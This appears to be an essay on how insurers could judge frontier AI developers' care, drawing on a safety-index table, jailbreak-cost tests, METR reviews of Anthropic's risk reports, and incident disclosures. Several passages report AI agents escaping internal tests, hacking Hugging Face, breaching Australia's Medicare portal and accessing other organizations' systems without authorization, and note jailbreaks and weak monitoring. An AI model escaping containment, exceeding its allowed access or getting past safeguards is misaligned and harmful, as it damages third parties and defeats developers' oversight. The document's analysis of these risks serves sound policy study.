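| Developer | Overall index score | Grade for safety framework | Grade for current harms | Answered the survey | Cost of a reliable jailbreak |
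|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B− | Yes | None found below $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes | None found below $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes | Under $300 |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D− | Yes | Not tested |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− | Yes | Not tested |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | No | Not tested |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | No | Under $300 ($24 in its weakest area) |
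| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | No | Not tested |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No | Not tested |

The nine scores vary widely, but the top three are fairly close. If two of the seven experts had graded Google DeepMind one letter higher in every domain, it would have overtaken OpenAI. An insurer would struggle to defend a large price difference based on such a small gap, particularly since the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

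Much of the wider spread concerns disclosure. One of the six domains grades how much a company shares, and the Future of Life Institute advises four of the nine companies to publish a full safety framework. The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. This may be because careful companies have more to report, but their answers also gave the experts evidence they could not have found elsewhere. The institute itself considers companies' stated commitments an unreliable guide to what they do.

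Compliance does not closely match the experts' grades either. Meta refused to sign the EU's code and xAI signed the code's safety chapter, yet the experts graded Meta's framework higher than xAI's. They also graded Meta's framework higher than Z.ai's and Alibaba's, but Meta did worse than both companies on current harms, a domain that includes benchmark results and the handling of serious incidents.

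FAR.AI's tests distinguish developers whose safety frameworks received similar grades. The experts graded OpenAI's framework C+ and Google DeepMind's C, but FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried. The test results are closer to a measure of care than the grades are, because Google could not have improved its result by rewriting a document. An insurer could also put such a test in a contract, for example by requiring that an agreed tester find no reliable jailbreak costing less than $10,000.

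Even so, the test measures only the safeguards that stop customers from misusing a released model, and these do little to contain a model before release. FAR.AI published OpenAI's good result in the same month that OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has compared developers on that second risk. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how it examined the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during those months. METR wrote a private report on each company, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, and the companies then decided which confidential evidence it could publish. An insurer that wants to compare the four should ask each for its private report, because the public one was a joint assessment and would be much less useful for setting four different premiums.

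### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes more about its risks than most competitors do, so its documents are a good test of what an insurer can learn from the public record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July of that year. In it, Anthropic gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend.

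Three METR researchers read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

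An insurer that had only the public report would have seen the right rating but not METR's explanation for it. If Anthropic's risk was low because its models could not yet do much harm, the rating was poor evidence of care. A careless driver whose car cannot exceed 20 miles an hour is also a low risk, but only until the driver buys a faster car. The rating could also go out of date during a one-year policy, since Anthropic keeps building more capable models.

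The insurer would also have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic left out of the public version some examples that led METR to conclude that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A premium credit based on Anthropic's public description of its monitoring would therefore have been too large.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. An insurer can therefore read METR's criticism, but not the examples behind it. The review was also fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and so could not check it against Anthropic's records.

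METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's previous report on the risk that AI could automate research and development. It found, among other faults, that Anthropic had surveyed too few of its staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. An underwriter who noted only that an outside reviewer had agreed with Anthropic would have misread both reviews.

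### An estimate just below two

The public and private versions of the August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that the increase was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

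Small differences like this matter when a contract depends on a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. If a policy required the developer to notify its insurer when it crossed such a threshold, an insurer with only the public version would have had little reason to ask whether it had. An insurer with the private version would have known that this was in doubt.

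METR then spent eleven weeks examining confidential records and interviewing Anthropic's researchers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Brinsa, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

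That reason applies less to an insurer, which does not build models and could sign a confidentiality agreement. But an insurer covering several frontier developers would hold each one's secrets, and a developer might reasonably worry about leaks. Any insurer that followed Weil's or Trout's proposals would need to resolve this concern before it could inspect any developer properly.

### Complying with a weaker promise

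State laws require large developers to follow their frameworks but let them change the commitments in those frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to remove its commitments to pause development unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's experts said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

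Suppose an insurer had sold a policy in January on condition that the developer complied with its own framework. If the framework required a pause after a certain test result, continuing would have breached the condition before the developer rewrote the framework, but not afterwards. The insurer would then have been covering a less restricted company at the old price, and a yearly compliance audit would have found nothing wrong.

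Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August risk reports. An insurer could treat any change to a threshold or a pause commitment as a reason to reassess the developer during the policy. It should not assume that the developer has become less careful, since a company may drop a promise it never expected to have to keep and work exactly as before. Four leading developers weakened their pause commitments, so that change would not help an insurer choose between them.

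A developer's sacrifices for safety are better evidence of care than its promises. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety. An insurer with the right to audit them could check this against records of computing use. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most of what companies say about safety is too unstructured to verify. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may teach a model to do well on the available tests without making it safer. If Cotra is right, better measurements would help an insurer more than a more diligent auditor would.

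### Thirty models on one certificate

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, a developer would release about 30 models during a one-year policy. It would release about 15 between the six-monthly reports that the FRONTIER Act would require, and about seven between quarterly tests like those AIUC runs on agents.

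An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would remain valid throughout, because it covers the organization's procedures. That is reasonable as long as the developer applies the same procedures to every model. But with a release nearly every two weeks, the staff who run those procedures have less time for each model, and an auditor who samples a few decisions a year will miss most decisions. Findings about a particular model go out of date sooner. FAR.AI published its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro in late July, and less than four months later Google had released several models in the Gemini 4 series.

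An insurer that tracked only public releases would also miss models that a developer uses internally. METR's assessment of Anthropic used the date a model became available to most employees, so it could include models that Anthropic never released. That date would work well in an insurance policy because the developer's records should show when staff got access. The insurer could require a summary of the safety tests before that date, whether or not the model was ever released.

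### Incidents that surface months later

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." An insurer that renewed OpenAI's cover in July or August could not have learned of the breach from the government or the public record. It would have had to rely on OpenAI to disclose it, and on whether the insurer's application form covered unauthorized access that had caused little damage.

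OpenAI's other incidents also emerged slowly. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who campaign against building superhuman AI, say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) that agents began escaping inside the company in May. In their account, OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that the events were worse than the company had first suggested.

Some delays happen because the developer does not know about the incident either. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained access to other organizations' systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further search of about 481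 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

If Anthropic had applied for insurance in February and said it knew of no such incidents, it would have been telling the truth. The August risk report disclosed another problem that Anthropic had overlooked. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that one of the company's classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, had a gap in its coverage for eleven months. Anthropic then had to revise its earlier, more favorable view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Full disclosure to an insurer would not have revealed either problem at the time, because Anthropic did not yet know about them. Somebody had to look for them, and outside review can prompt that search, as METR's did.

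These disclosures also make Anthropic look worse than a developer that never searched. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the same report, discusses several other lapses that Anthropic described, including agents that had access to sensitive resources and ran without monitoring or restrictions. An insurer that counted admitted incidents would charge Anthropic more than a competitor that had the same failures but reported fewer of them. Developers would soon learn to search less. The insurer could avoid this by asking every applicant how many transcripts it had searched, by what method, and what share of its systems those transcripts covered, and by giving credit for the search regardless of what it found.

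### What a discount is worth to a frontier developer

Even an insurer that could rank frontier developers perfectly would have little money to reward the best of them. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic discloses that its insurance did not fully pay for that settlement and that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

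In its S-1 filing, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s reputation*). It also warns that its current insurance may not be sufficient for the harm an AI incident could cause, and that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover it (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise.

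Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue buys $300 million of cover, which is about eleven days' revenue. Trout expects catastrophe cover to cost up to 10% of the limit, so the premium could be as high as $30 million a year. In the earlier example, the certificate reduced a firm's premium by about 45%, from $5.5 million to $3 million. A premium credit of the same percentage would save this developer about $14 million, or half a day's revenue.

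Suppose the developer must decide whether to delay a new model for two more weeks of testing. If it expects the model to bring in $1 billion a year, the delay could cost it about $38 million in revenue. The whole year's discount would not cover one such delay, and the developer might face the same choice several times a year. Competition adds to the cost. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warns investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position. For a developer with more revenue and the same cover, the discount would matter even less.

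Because the limit is small, insurance also does little to weaken a frontier developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. If a disaster cost $10 billion, $300 million of cover would pay 3%, and the developer would owe the rest, at least until its money ran out. Moral hazard is a bigger problem for losses that fit within the limit, such as a $200 million claim over bad medical advice, where the insurer might pay nearly everything. A credit could restore some of the lost incentive for these smaller losses, but state safety frameworks and transparency reports mostly concern catastrophes. An insurer would do better to base the credit on precautions against the claims it expects to pay.

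A developer might care more about getting cover at all than about its price. If an insurer offered $1 billion of cover only to developers that allowed an inspection like METR's, a company with uncapped promises to its customers might well agree to the inspection. It is doubtful that insurers could raise that much, since Trout expects the market to fail for limits well beyond $500 million.

Compliance documents may be more directly useful for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when investors or others sue a company's leaders. Anthropic's filing also discloses rising costs for this insurance, according to Sellers. Once the company's shares trade publicly, investors who lose money after an accident could sue over misleading statements about safety. An insurer covering those suits would have good reason to compare the public and private versions of a risk report line by line. That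 comparison would help show whether the company had described its risks accurately, but a company can do that while taking too little care to reduce them.
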